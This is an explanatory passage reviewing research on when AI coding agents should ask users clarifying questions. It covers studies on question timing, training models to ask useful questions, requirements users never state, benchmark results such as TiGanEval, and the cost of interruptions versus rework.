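By default, agents tend to ask late or not at all. Gulati and colleagues gave three models a tool for asking questions during simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 completed only 3% of its sessions successfully and Claude 11%, so it is hard to tell from these sessions whether the questions helped.

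An agent can also ask too early. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the text of the database tasks but no access to the databases, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. Many gaps become apparent only when an agent sees the data. The SWE-Clar results are consistent with this, because those agents could read the project's files before asking. Both studies support reading first, then asking, then writing code.

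### Training agents to ask about software

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) first examined which missing details do the most harm. They removed different kinds of information from SWE-Bench Verified issues, which cut a coding agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. They then used Shapley values to estimate how much each kind matters, by averaging how much it changes the predicted result when added to different combinations of the others.

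Information about the error, such as an error message, had the highest value (0.18), followed by details of how to make the fix (0.10) and the expected behaviour (0.06). The margins of error overlap, so this order is tentative.

The researchers also looked at which questions users could answer. A user can probably answer "What URL appears in the error message?" but is unlikely to know the internal state of the program's cache. They counted a question as answerable if the full issue contained the answer and the shortened version didn't. This is only a rough guide, since the person who reported a bug may know things they didn't write down.

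The researchers used both findings to train a small model with 8 billion parameters, rewarding it more for questions about important kinds of information and for questions the user could answer. The model writes its questions before any coding starts, and a separate agent gets the answers and writes the code. The agent solved 36.8% of the issues with an average of 3.0 questions per issue from this model, about as many as it solved with an average of 5.1 from GPT-5. Every issue in this test was incomplete, so the test doesn't show whether the model would ask no questions when none are needed.

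Trinh and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3 32B, to ask clarifying questions as it worked. A question about a real gap earned 0.3, and an irrelevant or repeated question lost 0.1. At the end, the model earned a further reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. The trained model asked about more of the gaps, and a larger share of its questions were relevant, even though the rewards for individual questions alone favor asking whenever a question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant.

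Training on database queries also improved the model's questions about programming tasks, and vice versa. This suggests the model learned something more general than which details database queries tend to omit. But the tests included only 30 tasks of each kind, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The wording of a question matters too. In an example from *ClarEval* (2026), a user wanted a program to "organize" some items. GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting them and, if so, in which order. This question offered a likely reading, so the user could confirm it and give the order in a few words. Qwen2.5-Coder began with less relevant questions and took three turns to reach the sorting order.

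### When the user doesn't know the answer

Questions don't help much with a requirement the user has never thought of. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, give the example of an online shop where payments keep timing out. The owner asks an agent to add a module that retries them. But the shop's records show that timed-out payments have usually gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The owner doesn't know this, and an agent can learn it only by reading the records.

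Their benchmark, TiGanEval, has 64 software and research tasks like this. Each has five requirements that an agent can discover from the project, and the user's first instruction covers at most two of them. If the work fails, the simulated user reports a visible consequence, such as a double charge, and the agent tries again, for up to four submissions in total. The table shows how often three of the models met all five requirements.

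| Model | All requirements given | Partial instruction, first attempt | Partial instruction, within four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3% | 28.1% | 62.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 75.0% | 21.9% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% |

The benchmark measures whether agents work out what a task needs, which Liu and colleagues call outcome alignment. Agents can fall short partly because they take instructions too literally. On the first attempt, the eight strongest models met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements when prompted to treat the instruction as evidence than when prompted to treat it as complete.

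Even with the better prompt, agents often ignored what they found. Liu and colleagues examined 100 failures and attributed 72 to poor use of the evidence. In 21 of the 100, the agent ran a test that showed the problem but never fixed it.

In 56 of 100 real sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of people's conversations with coding agents, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. An agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that people added later by reading the project carefully, but the rest depended on information from the user. These figures measure missing requirements, not how often agents stopped to ask or how often people interrupted them.

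In the Upwork conversations behind SWE-Clar, on average 69% of the requirements that human clients added after their first request appeared in the first quarter of the conversation. This supports asking early, but nearly a third came later, and some clients may not have thought of those sooner.

### Interruptions and rework

Coding products already give agents ways to ask users questions. According to Trinh and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Code has a tool for this, and OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor have interactive modes. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* describes Codex's plan mode, in which the agent gathers information and proposes a plan before it writes any code.

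When Liu and colleagues had three models write a plan before starting work, none of them met all five requirements more often than they did without one. The agents often stopped exploring too soon and wrote plans that covered only part of the task. No user checked the plans, so the test doesn't show how many mistakes a knowledgeable user would have caught.

One argument for interrupting people less is that an agent's work is cheap. In SWE-Clar, model use for an average task cost about $0.10 with GPT-5.6 Luna and $5.39 with GPT-6 Astra. Suppose an assumption has a one in ten chance of being wrong, and correcting it would take $5 and ten minutes of the user's time. On average, assuming would then take 50 cents and one minute. A programmer concentrating on something else could easily lose more than that by stopping to answer a question.

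This calculation holds only if someone notices the mistake and the agent then corrects it completely. In TiGanEval, the eight strongest models fixed only 37% to 59% of the problems in their next attempt after the user reported them. Most often, they repaired the case the user had mentioned but left the underlying rule broken. Some mistakes, such as deleting customers' accounts, also do harm that rework can't undo.

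Agents can avoid many interruptions without taking such risks. An agent can read the project first, then send its remaining questions in one message before it starts coding, while the user is likely to be there. If another question comes up overnight, the agent can choose an option that is easy to reverse, record the choice for the user to check in the morning, and leave anything irreversible until then.
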